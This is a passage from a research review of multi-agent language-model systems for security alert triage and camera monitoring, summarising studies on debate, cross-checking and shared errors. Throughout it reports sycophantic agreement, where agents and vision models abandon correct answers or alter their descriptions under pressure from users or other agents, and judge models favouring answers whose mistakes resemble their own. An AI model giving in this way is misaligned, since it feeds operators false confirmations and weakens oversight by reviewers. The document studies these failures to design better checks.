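*CORTEX*, the 2025 system mentioned earlier, also divides triage among several agents. One agent reads the alert and chooses among seven procedures, such as the one for impossible travel. Specialist agents follow the chosen procedures and query the company's records. A final agent combines their findings and must escalate the alert if any procedure calls for it.

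Wei and colleagues compared CORTEX with single agents on investigations from real security teams. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2% for CORTEX, 24.9% for a single agent with the same search tools, and 29.8% for one without tools. On alerts that needed action, CORTEX had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the tool-using agent. CORTEX used nearly six times as many tokens as the tool-using agent and took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45. In describing the experiment, they name OpenAI's software kit for building agents but no model.

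The false-positive figure is hard to interpret for two reasons. Wei and colleagues define the rate in terms of "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which, taken literally, describes missed threats. They also list recall among their measures but do not report it. The rise in F1 suggests a real improvement of some kind, but an exchange between agents may not be the cause. CORTEX also had specialist procedures and made more than twice as many searches, and the team did not test it without the cross-checking.

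*LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), reports a larger reduction, citing a 2025 paper by Hmimou and colleagues in which a three-agent system cut the false-positive rate by 41.3%. One agent analyses logs, another verifies emails and the third scans IP addresses, and the system correlates their findings. An agent that reads only logs would miss a suspicious email that an employee received an hour before an odd login, so combining sources could well remove false alarms.

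That benefit comes from wider evidence. Xu and colleagues do not mention any stage at which the agents contest one another's claims, and they do not state the baseline for the 41.3%. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a test for detecting insider threats, describes work that correlates email, server and IP activity as an improvement over alerts from a single source. If single-source alerts were also the baseline for the 41.3%, the comparison changed both the evidence and the number of agents, so it cannot isolate the effect of an exchange between agents.

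*MALCDF* (2025) has the same difficulty in a much smaller experiment. Its four agents raised three false alarms on 50 records and caught 15 of 17 threats, while a single model raised four false alarms and caught 10. The comparison does not separate the effect of communication between the agents from that of their extra roles, and a difference of one false alarm could easily be chance.

### Two studies that varied the debate itself

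*Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an older system, offers a more direct test. It uses GPT-3.5-turbo to search records of logins, emails, files and websites for insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access. One agent breaks the task into smaller checks, and another writes a small program for each, such as one that compares an employee's logins with past habits. Two more agents, the Executors, run the checks separately and reach their own conclusions. If they disagree, each reads the other's results and reasoning and revises its answer, until they agree or reach a limit on rounds.

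The debate was meant to catch summaries that contradict the Executor's own findings. For example, an Executor might find that an employee had downloaded a malicious file, then call the whole record harmless in its summary. A second reader can spot that contradiction without new evidence.

Song and colleagues ran the system without the debate, using one Executor's first answer, and separately without the tools. The table gives false-positive rates on three sets of simulated logs.

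| Logs | Full system | Without debate | Without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT r4.2 | 3.7% | 6.9% | 13.7% |
| CERT r5.2 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| PicoDomain | 6.7% | 7.2% | 31.3% |

Debate also raised the detection rate slightly, from 93.5% to 95.8% on the first set and by less on the others, so it seems to have reduced both kinds of error, although Song and colleagues describe its effect as minimal. The tools made a much bigger difference because they let the Executors compare an employee's behaviour with records outside the model's limited input.

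The figures for CERT r4.2 without debate are inconsistent. The system is reported to detect 93.5% of threats and clear 93.1% of harmless cases, with an overall accuracy of 94.6%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the first two figures, so it has to lie between them. At least one of the three must be wrong or measured differently, so the drop in the false-alarm rate from 6.9% to 3.7% with debate needs some caution. The rates for the full system also imply that about 39% of the cases scored on this set were malicious. Malicious entries make up only about 0.02% of the underlying logs, so a security team would see far lower precision than the 94% in the test.

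*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) compares debate with voting, which *Audit-LLM* did not. Three agents look for security flaws in program code. The researchers varied the maximum number of debate rounds from zero, where the agents only voted, to five, and chose two as the best balance of accuracy and cost. False positives fell when the system followed a conservative strategy after the debate. That strategy makes the system stricter, so the arguments may have had little to do with the reduction.

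### Checking reports against independent data

Reviewers in these systems mostly assume that the records and tools are accurate. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested what happens when they are not. Four automatic detectors labelled samples of network traffic as harmless or as a type of attack. A language model, much like an assessor with four describers, read their labels and stated confidence before giving a verdict. Zhang then replaced some labels with wrong ones.

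When one of the four detectors was wrong, Qwen2.5-7B was right 64% to 72% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 50% to 54%. In the remaining cases, the models usually abstained and seldom adopted the wrong label. In a security team, an abstention would send the case to an analyst. When three detectors gave the same wrong answer, neither model was right more than 8% of the time.

Llama also had trouble when unaltered detectors disagreed. On 300 such samples, it declined to decide on 63% and was right on 37%, while a statistical rule that gave more weight to the more reliable detectors was at least 99% accurate. Instructing Llama to reason step by step lowered its accuracy to 23%.

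Zhang then added a check that the faulty detectors could not influence. It compares the raw traffic with known examples of each type and reports which type the traffic most resembles. With this check, accuracy rose to between 84% and 88% even when three of the four detectors were wrong. Little of the improvement was due to the language model. The comparison alone was right in almost every case, and a fixed rule for using it did as well as the model or better unless most of the detectors were wrong.

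The check was that reliable because its reference examples were correctly labelled. When Zhang put errors into those labels, they carried over into the system's results. The system still did better than the alternatives when two or more detectors were faulty, but with one or none, counting the check as one more vote worked better than using it to settle the dispute.

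## Experiments on agents that give in to each other

Accurate records are little help if one agent adopts another's view because the other asserted it, without new evidence. This is called sycophantic agreement. Researchers first studied it in chatbots that agree with their users, and they often trace it to training that rewards answers people like. In an alert system, it can cause false alerts or missed threats.

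Suppose the frames show a fox, which the describer reports as a low, dark shape at the foot of the fence. The assessor asks it to confirm that a man is crawling towards the gate. The describer replies that the shape is consistent with a crawling man, and the alert goes out. The idea of a man came from the assessor's question, but the operator receives a false alarm that two agents appear to have checked. When the describer in the child-abduction prototype "confirmed signs of distress", it may have seen the distress again or merely agreed.

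Suppose the describer reports a man in a reflective jacket kneeling at the fence with cutters. The assessor asks what he is doing there at two in the morning, and the describer answers that he is a maintenance worker repairing the wire. Nothing in the frames shows who he is, but the assessor accepts the explanation and stops treating him as a threat, so the system misses an intruder. The bias towards innocent descriptions that Domingos and colleagues reported makes such answers more likely. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) points to the same weakness in models that judge images, as its title indicates.

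Some deference is sensible because an assessor that cannot see the frames has to rely on the describer for what they contain. Experiments seldom show why a model changed its answer. Most measure how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. In Choi and colleagues' urn model, these changes cancel out on average.

### How many right answers debate overturns

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested teams of three agents on common-sense questions, exam questions from the MMLU set and school mathematics. Each agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, in ten combinations. The agents answered separately, then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. The table gives the accuracy of the majority answer before and after debate for five of the teams, averaged over five runs of 100 questions.

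| Team | Common sense | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

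Ten teams debated questions in three subjects, and debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on common sense. For the team of two Llamas and a Mistral, the accuracy of the majority answer on common sense fell by eight percentage points. Individual agents that changed their answers also went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. The strongest model's accuracy barely changed when it debated copies of itself, and many of the smaller differences are within the variation between runs.

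An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. In a two-agent system, an agent that disagrees is always in that position. The instructions may have encouraged agents to change their answers, because they presented the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and asked for an updated answer. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This did not significantly reduce how many right answers the agents abandoned, and in many cases they abandoned more.

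Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, used larger models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and five rounds of debate. They took the questions on which the agents first disagreed and at least one was right, and measured how often the debate ended with at least one agent wrong. For two Qwen agents on a harder set of exam questions, this happened 62.7% of the time, or on about 10% of all questions. This implies that on about another 6% of all questions, the agent with the wrong answer switched to the right one. The 10% includes questions on which the agents still disagreed at the end, so the right agent gave in on fewer than 10% of questions.

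The gains and losses roughly cancelled. Two Qwen agents scored 66.6% after debate, and one agent alone scored 66.5%. On common-sense questions the pair scored 83.6%, below the single agent's 85.5%. Three Qwen agents did better on the exam questions, with 72.1%, but they were again compared only with a single agent, so a vote without debate might have produced the same gain.

Yao and colleagues attribute the failures to sycophancy. They had GPT-5-mini rate how much each agent echoed the others, and the ratings correlated strongly (0.90) with how often agents abandoned right answers. Some of that correlation comes from the rating method, because they told the model to look for agents that changed their answers to match others. The ratings also rose in later rounds, and the team recommends stopping the debate after two or three rounds.

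### Conformity, fragile reasoning and the voting rule

Agents can abandon right answers for reasons other than sycophancy. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tried to separate the causes using teams of ten copies of the same small model. Each agent answered a question, then revised its answer twice after reading the other nine agents' answers and reasoning. In one control, agents saw only their own previous answer when revising. In another, they read reasoning about unrelated problems. In every version, the most common answer became the team's answer.

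The experiments used GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with large and unusual numbers, and a set of difficult exam questions in subjects such as physics and logic. In the table below, the second column gives the share of right answers that became wrong in the final round of debate, and the third gives the share of wrong answers that became right. The last three columns give accuracy.

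| Test and model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | One agent, one answer | Debate | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
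| Exams, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Exams, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

Debate beat a single answer in four of the six cases. Revising alone beat debate in all six, although the differences for Llama were not significant. Reading other agents' work therefore added nothing to the benefit of a second attempt. It also caused fewer of the lost answers than readers might infer from the table, since Qwen agents on the mathematics test lost 6.9% of their right answers in debate and 6.2% when they revised alone.

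**Conformity** means that agents move towards the most common answer. On the exam questions, debate raised average agreement within Qwen teams to 90.1%, compared with 81.7% for agents that revised alone, but the debating teams were less accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also report a "sycophancy rate" of 85.5% for these teams. That figure probably overstates the problem, because their appendix defines the rate as the share of all agents whose answer matches the majority's, including those that started with it.

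**Fragility to added context** means that extra text disrupts a model's reasoning, whatever the text recommends. Ministral lost 70% of its right answers on the mathematics test, but agreement within its teams fell from 55.2% to 42.3%, so the agents were not simply following the majority. Accuracy was also lower when agents read reasoning about unrelated problems (31.3%) than when they revised alone (48.3%). An assessor that receives a long transcript or many log records could have the same problem even without pressure to agree.

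Answer length also caused a simpler problem in an earlier run of the exam questions, which limited each answer to 350 tokens. In debate, 82% of Ministral's final answers were unreadable because the model ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens solved this.

A **failure of the consensus rule** occurs when at least one agent has the right answer but the vote selects another. After debate, at least one Qwen agent had the right answer to 74.3% of the exam questions, but the team chose it on only 60.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna link this gap to conformity. Yet the gap was larger when agents revised alone, at 87.7% against 66.7%, so the vote missed right answers even without debate. Debate instead reduced the share of questions that any agent got right. With ten agents and four options, some of the agents' right answers were guesses that no voting rule could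 have identified.

Using a larger model did not solve the problem. In a smaller trial on the mathematics test, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% when the agents revised alone. Qwen3-8B did better in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering, and it changed few answers. In the first exchange on the exam questions, 3.3% of its answers went from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. Its accuracy on those questions was 86% with a plain vote, 87% when the agents revised alone and 90% with debate. Debate lowered its mathematics score from 73% to 72%. These differences are uncertain because each test had only 100 questions, but they are a reason not to assume that the reasoning models of late 2026 give in as readily as the small models in these studies.

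### Leading questions about images and video

A describer faces a more specific test than these debaters, because it has to report what an image shows after receiving a message that suggests an answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) reproduced that situation with five recent models and 462 questions about clocks, medical slides, mathematical figures and photographs of people. They kept only the questions that a model first answered correctly, then had a simulated user assert a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer when the user simply stated it.

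| Model | Statement came with the question | Statement came after the model had answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 78.9% | 68.1% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 66.8% | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 52.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 40.3% |

The second column resembles a leading question from the assessor, and the third resembles pushback against a description. Other wordings, including appeals to authority and claims that most people agreed, had less effect overall. An assessor could therefore mislead a describer by stating its suspicion as a fact.

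The models often changed their description of the image as well as their conclusion. With the clocks, models that gave in usually began by reading the picture differently. Islam and colleagues treat this as exploratory, but it matters for alert systems because an assessor that reads only text would mistake the altered description for new evidence.

Rates were highest on the medical slides, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 conceded ground in its reasoning 95.7% of the time when the wrong answer came after its own. Those questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model that could not interpret a slide would still be right half the time, and some of the answers it gave up were probably guesses. The high rate is still a concern for cameras at night, because the describer may also be guessing.

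Video models also abandon right answers when challenged. Zhou, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery in Motion*, asked nine models multiple-choice questions about 367 clips, using seven kinds of misleading prompt. On average, the models abandoned 27.8% of their right answers. When simply asked whether they were sure, they abandoned 24.1%. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL abandoned 44.9%, the 72-billion version 15.3%, and GPT-4o mini 13.9%. These rates are probably higher than for ordinary footage, because the researchers selected clips on which the smallest Qwen model had been easy to mislead. Answers about what would happen next were among the easiest to overturn, and answers about where a scene took place were among the hardest. An assessor's questions about what a person intends are closer to questions about what will happen next.

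Later tests suggest the problem has persisted. *Spatiotemporal Sycophancy* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro became far less accurate when users denied what a video showed. In *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026) disputed models' moral judgements of images without offering new evidence. The models changed right judgements to wrong ones much more often than the reverse. Average sycophancy rates were 33.5% to 42.9% for open models and 7.3% to 16.4% for proprietary ones.

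In all these tests the pressure came from a user, and models may treat another agent differently. But in many systems, the describer receives the assessor's message in the same form as a user's request.

### Mixing agreeable and stubborn agents

Researchers have tested several ways to reduce conformity, mostly on question answering rather than threat alerts. One is to control how agreeable each agent is. Yao and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions, ranging from a "troublemaker" that puts accuracy before agreement to a "peacemaker" that tries to please the other agents, and tested the possible pairings.

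Pairs of peacemakers, agents told to be agreeable, generally did badly. When two Qwen agents debated common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% with two peacemakers to 83.9% with the best pairing, compared with 83.6% without special instructions. When Qwen debated Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, compared with 81.0% without instructions. The team recommends mixing agreeable and stubborn agents, but the best Qwen-Llama result came from two troublemakers, who were both stubborn. Every pairing scored below the 85.5% of a single Qwen agent, and choosing the best of dozens of pairings by their scores on the same questions overstates how well it performs.

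Adding a judge helped more. With a Qwen judge, two Qwen debaters scored 86.7% on the common-sense questions, up from 83.6%. The judge's agreeableness made little difference. An alert system with only a describer and an assessor might therefore gain more from a third agent than from adjusting the personalities of the first two.

### Hiding the other agent's reasoning

AIDA hides the investigator's private reasoning from its reviewer, but its developers did not measure what effect this had. In the closest test, Bertalanič and Fortuna compared agents that saw each other's answers and reasoning with agents that revised alone and saw neither. The agents that revised alone were more accurate by 1.7 to 6.0 points in five of the six cases, and by 27.6 points in the sixth, Ministral on the mathematics test. Showing each Qwen agent two other answers instead of nine made no clear difference, so hiding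 only some of the answers may achieve little.

Working alone does not always help, since self-review made GPT-4.1's decisions on security alerts worse. The mathematics test may have favoured revision because first answers were limited to four lines and a second attempt gave the model more room to work. A describer and an assessor also have to exchange information if only one of them has seen the frames. Li and colleagues' forecasting experiment suggests a compromise in which agents share arguments and citations but not probability estimates. In an alert system, the assessor could ask about the frames without revealing whether it suspects a threat.

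### Asking neutral questions

"Is the man crawling?" is a leading question because it assumes the shape is a man; a neutral question would be how high the shape reaches against the fence posts. Zhou and colleagues tested a related idea on the smallest Qwen2.5-VL model. The three most relevant frames were first selected using a neutral prompt, and the model then answered from those frames alone, with the misleading message still present. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 44.9% to 30.4%.

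The benefit of neutral frame selection depended on the type of pressure. It reduced losses from 57.7% to 17.9% under strongly worded disagreement that named no answer, but only from 60.5% to 59.3% when the user explicitly rejected the right answer. It also worked less well on some other models.

Telling the model to check its answer against the video raised average losses to 52.8%. A majority vote over three attempts left them at 44.7%, which suggests that the model gives in consistently rather than by chance. Having a describer look again may therefore fail if its instructions still contain the assessor's accusation.

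The strongest remedy Zhou and colleagues tried was to subtract a pattern associated with sycophantic prompts from the model's internal activity. Losses of right answers fell to 19.5%, and for another model, LLaVA-OneVision, to zero on five of the seven kinds of prompt. The measure counts only these losses, so a model that never changed its answers would also score zero. Such a describer would resist leading questions but might not correct a real mistake. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial services.

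Another option, supported by Lai and Huang's results, is to keep the describer's first, unprompted account in view. Islam and colleagues took questions on which a model had given in to every kind of pressure. They replaced the model's reasoning with its earlier, correct reasoning and left the user's claim in place. This restored 79.2% of the answers about mathematical figures but only 31.4% of those about medical slides. Earlier reasoning seems to protect a calculation better than a judgement about what is visible, and such judgements are the describer's main task.

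### Debating only when the first answer shows doubt

The last remedy is to skip debates that are unlikely to help. In *iMAD* (2026), Fan, Yoon and Ji had a single agent answer a question, argue for an alternative and state its confidence in each. They then used a small classifier to detect signs of hesitation from 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, and held a three-agent debate only if the first answer looked doubtful. The researchers trained the classifier on two other sets of questions.

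They tested it with Gemini 2.0 Flash on three sets of text questions and three sets of questions about images. The table gives the share of all questions on which the final answer differed from the single agent's.

| Question set | Always debate: wrong to right | Always debate: right to wrong | iMAD: wrong to right | iMAD: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 11.9% | 6.6% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
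| General exams | 6.9% | 4.2% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| School mathematics | 19.1% | 14.0% | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| Images needing outside knowledge | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Everyday images | 9.2% | 5.7% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| School science with images | 7.9% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 0.9% |

Unlike in Wynn and colleagues' study, debate corrected more answers than it spoiled on every set, perhaps partly because the agents here had distinct roles. Selective debate missed some of the corrections but mostly avoided turning correct answers into wrong ones. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 71.3% for the single agent to 76.4% with constant debate and 84.8% with iMAD. On the other five sets, iMAD was between 0.3 points worse and 1.4 points better than constant debate, and it used 57% to 70% fewer tokens.

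An alert system could use this method to start a debate whenever the assessor is unsure, even if it leans towards "no threat". The system might then catch threats that would never reach a debate if only suspicion could start one. It could also mean more debates. iMAD debated between 4% and 22% of the questions, which would be about 440 to 2,190 of the 10,000 clips in the earlier example, compared with 1,008 when only suspicion starts a debate.

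Confident mistakes, like the investigator's in the mail-login case, could still go undetected. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with high confidence, and that the classifier missed some errors because the text sounded fluent and certain.

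## Measurements of errors that agents share

When an agent gives in, at least one agent in the exchange started with the right answer. Agents can also all be wrong from the start. Suppose two agents look at the frames separately and both mistake the fence's shadow for a crawling man. Neither has the correct answer to bring to a debate, and the operator is likely to take their agreement as confirmation of the threat.

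When debates fail, it often seems to be because the agents reinforce one another's errors. In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested three debate methods on 13 sets of questions, six of them about images, using small open models and GPT-4o-mini. They then read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In 17, a right answer came up during the debate but was not chosen in the final selection step. In the other 18, a correct agent conformed to a wrong consensus, or the debate broke down through repetition or changes of format. Because the sample contains only failures, it does not show how often debate fails.

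### How researchers measure shared errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for shared developers.

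Random picking is a weak baseline, because almost any model is prone to choosing certain wrong options. The measure also does not work for alerts. A verdict of "threat" or "no threat" has only one wrong answer, so two agents that are both wrong always agree. For a veto, the important figure is how often both agents are wrong about the same clip.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure that captures this, called error consistency. It takes the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong (c_obs) and compares it with the share expected if their errors were unrelated (c_exp):

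error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two agents each wrongly flag 100 of 1,000 harmless clips, and 55 of those clips are the same. Both agents are right about 855 clips and both are wrong about 55, so c_obs is 0.91. If their errors were unrelated, c_obs would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. Error consistency is therefore 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. When two agents have the same error rate, as here, error consistency equals ρ in the veto formula. A site owner could estimate ρ by running both agents separately on clips known to be harmless.

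Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also uses the probabilities models assign to each option, and it counts two different wrong options as a disagreement. They applied it to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This matches Kim and colleagues' result, but both teams used the same leaderboard, so the findings are not fully independent.

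Shared errors also affect a third agent that acts as judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). A judge from the assessor's own model family may therefore approve the assessor's mistakes.

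Two 2026 papers also report that models share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting because surprising outcomes mislead everyone, but the paper gives a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

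### A measured correlation in the veto formula

In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) measured correlations between the scores of 17 open vision-language models, which read images as well as text. The models came from eight families, where a family is a developer's line of related models, such as Qwen2.5-VL. On 20,001 questions about everyday pictures, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. The averages were 0.59 and 0.46 on a second set of questions, and 0.73 and 0.58 on a third.

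The table applies the veto formula to the results for everyday pictures, using the earlier example of 10,000 clips with ten threats. Each agent again has 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The last column shows how many false alarms a single agent would raise if it were strict enough to match the pair's recall.

| Second agent | ρ | False alarms | Recall | False alarms from one stricter agent |
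|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 999 | 90.0% | 999 |
| Same family | 0.67 | 702 | 87.0% | about 755 |
| Different family | 0.53 | 576 | 85.8% | about 675 |

A second agent from the same family removes 30% of the false alarms, but a stricter threshold on the first agent would achieve about four fifths of that reduction without a second model. A second agent from another family removes 42%, and a stricter threshold would achieve about three quarters of that reduction.

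These figures are rough because Bugaud measured accuracy on questions about pictures rather than false alarms. Some of the correlation may also come from the scoring method. An answer's score depends on how many of ten human annotators gave it, so a question that divides the annotators can lower every model's score at once. A site's own ρ could be higher or lower.

Adding more models adds little independent judgment. Bugaud estimates from the pattern of correlations that the 17 models are equivalent to about three independent voters. The simpler formula given earlier, which uses only the average correlation, would put the number below two.

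### Overlooking the same part of an image

Several models can ignore the same visible detail. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) tested six vision-language models by blurring the part of an image that a question asked about and measuring how much the probabilities for the first word of the answer changed. On three sets of questions about visible details, the probabilities hardly changed for 40% to 97% of the questions, depending on the model and the set. At the fence, this would be like blurring the animal's legs and getting the same description.

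The models tended to ignore the same images. Zhang ranked the images by how strongly each model reacted to the blur, and the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.40. It was 0.51 for pairs from the same family and 0.37 for pairs from different families.

The cause seems to lie partly in how models use their input. A vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which writes the answer from them. Zhang took 83 images for which the blur had barely affected Qwen3-VL-8B and trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output. For each of the six models, the classifier could tell blurred images from clear ones 72% to 79% of the time, but the model's most likely first word changed for only 2% to 11% of the images. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the blur that had little effect on the language model's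 answer. Detecting a blur is easier than recognising an object, though, so the encoder may not have captured the detail the question was about.

A model can ignore a region and still answer correctly, because the rest of the picture may contain enough information. When asked whether an object was present, Qwen3-VL-8B was wrong on 10.5% of images in the fifth it reacted to least and on none in the fifth it reacted to most. On another set the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% in the first group and 25% in the second. The more worrying cases are six images that three models all misread with over 99% confidence. Their mistakes included answering that visible objects were absent and getting colours wrong. Checking one model's answers against another's would not have caught these errors, and neither would a confidence threshold.

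Agreement is more informative when models make different mistakes. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) had four commercial models report which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. Each model matched the majority answer almost exactly as often as it was correct. One GPT setting matched the majority 97.2% of the time and was correct 97.0% of the time, while the figures for one Gemini setting were 44.2% and 43.0%. The exception was a chart on which every symbol pointed right. The models already leaned towards answering "right", so they could agree and be correct without reading the symbols.

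The same thing could happen in a trial of a camera system. If nearly all the test clips are harmless, describers that tend to give innocent explanations will agree with one another and look accurate, even if they cannot recognise an intruder.

### Facts that never enter the discussion

Agents can also miss a threat because the one that holds the decisive fact never mentions it. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks to test this. In one, four agents must choose where to send people in an evacuation. All four know that West City has a bridge and well-supplied hotels, that East Town has a tunnel and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others do not:

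- the river is just below the bridge;
- a dam upstream is about to release water;
- a supply truck was heading for the tunnel;
- a huge fire is blocking the truck.

Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill.

Across 15 models, teams of agents that each held only part of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The best team, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1%. A model's skill at solving the tasks alone did not reliably predict how well its teams did.

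The agents could use the missing facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, Li, Naito and Shirado made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Just telling GPT-4.1 agents to share all their information was less effective, raising accuracy only to 46.7% in a separate test on three tasks.

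Instructing one of four agents to disagree helped some models and harmed others. It raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 but cut it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A more specific procedure helped all three models that the team tried. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then summed up the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. This raised accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% with GPT-4.1, from 17.3% to 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 4.3% to 74.3% with the smaller Flash-Lite.

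The low starting scores are a worst case. The team designed the tasks so that the facts everyone knew pointed to a wrong answer, and for most tasks it also required that GPT-4.1 agents usually fail before any discussion. People find such tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts.

A security team could face a similar problem if one agent reads login records and another reads email. The login may look like ordinary VPN use, while only the email agent has the record showing that the employee opened a suspicious attachment an hour earlier. If the agents discuss only the login, they may agree to dismiss the alert. Having each agent list its findings before anyone proposes a verdict would reduce that risk. Agents can easily list a dozen facts, but listing thousands of log lines is impractical,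 so they still have to decide what matters. *Consilience* (2026) argues that fixed turn-taking is too rigid for this because it cannot adapt to what is still missing. Discussion also cannot recover a record that no agent retrieved, as in the attack that all of AIDA's roles agreed to dismiss.

### The same idea of what looks suspicious

Agents can share a poor sense of what counts as suspicious even when they have an accurate and complete description. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave GPT-4 with vision, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet frames from 928 videos that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras had posted online. These were early models, which their developers have since replaced several times. The researchers asked each model whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police.

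In one video, a man stood at a front door looking through some papers. GPT-4 answered that there was no crime, but when asked about the police, it recommended calling them because the man seemed to be lingering and might be stealing mail. GPT-4 recommended calling the police for 11.9% of the videos in which human annotators saw no crime, Gemini for 38.5% and Claude for 43.0%. The GPT-4 figure excludes its refusals, which made up about 80% of its responses to the police question.

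The models often disagreed about individual videos. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different answers for 30.4% of them, and GPT-4 and Claude for 76.8%, counting "it depends" as different from yes or no. But all three were more likely to recommend calling the police for videos recorded at night, by 33 to 48 percentage points after Jain and colleagues controlled for the activity shown and other factors. A system that combined these models would have raised many of its false alarms at night, when a fence camera is most useful.

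However, the shared reaction to darkness would have made only a small contribution to the correlation between the models' errors. About a third of the videos were filmed at night. If darkness had the same effect in videos without a crime, it would have added about 0.11 to the correlation between Gemini's and Claude's false alarms, by a rough calculation. Two models can therefore share a bias and still correct many of each other's mistakes, but they are least likely to do so under the conditions that trigger the bias.

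GPT-4 and Gemini also recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the prompts did not mention the neighbourhood. Jain and colleagues found no sign that any model flagged people with darker skin more often. They suggest that developers had concentrated on the skin-tone bias they expected and missed the neighbourhood bias.

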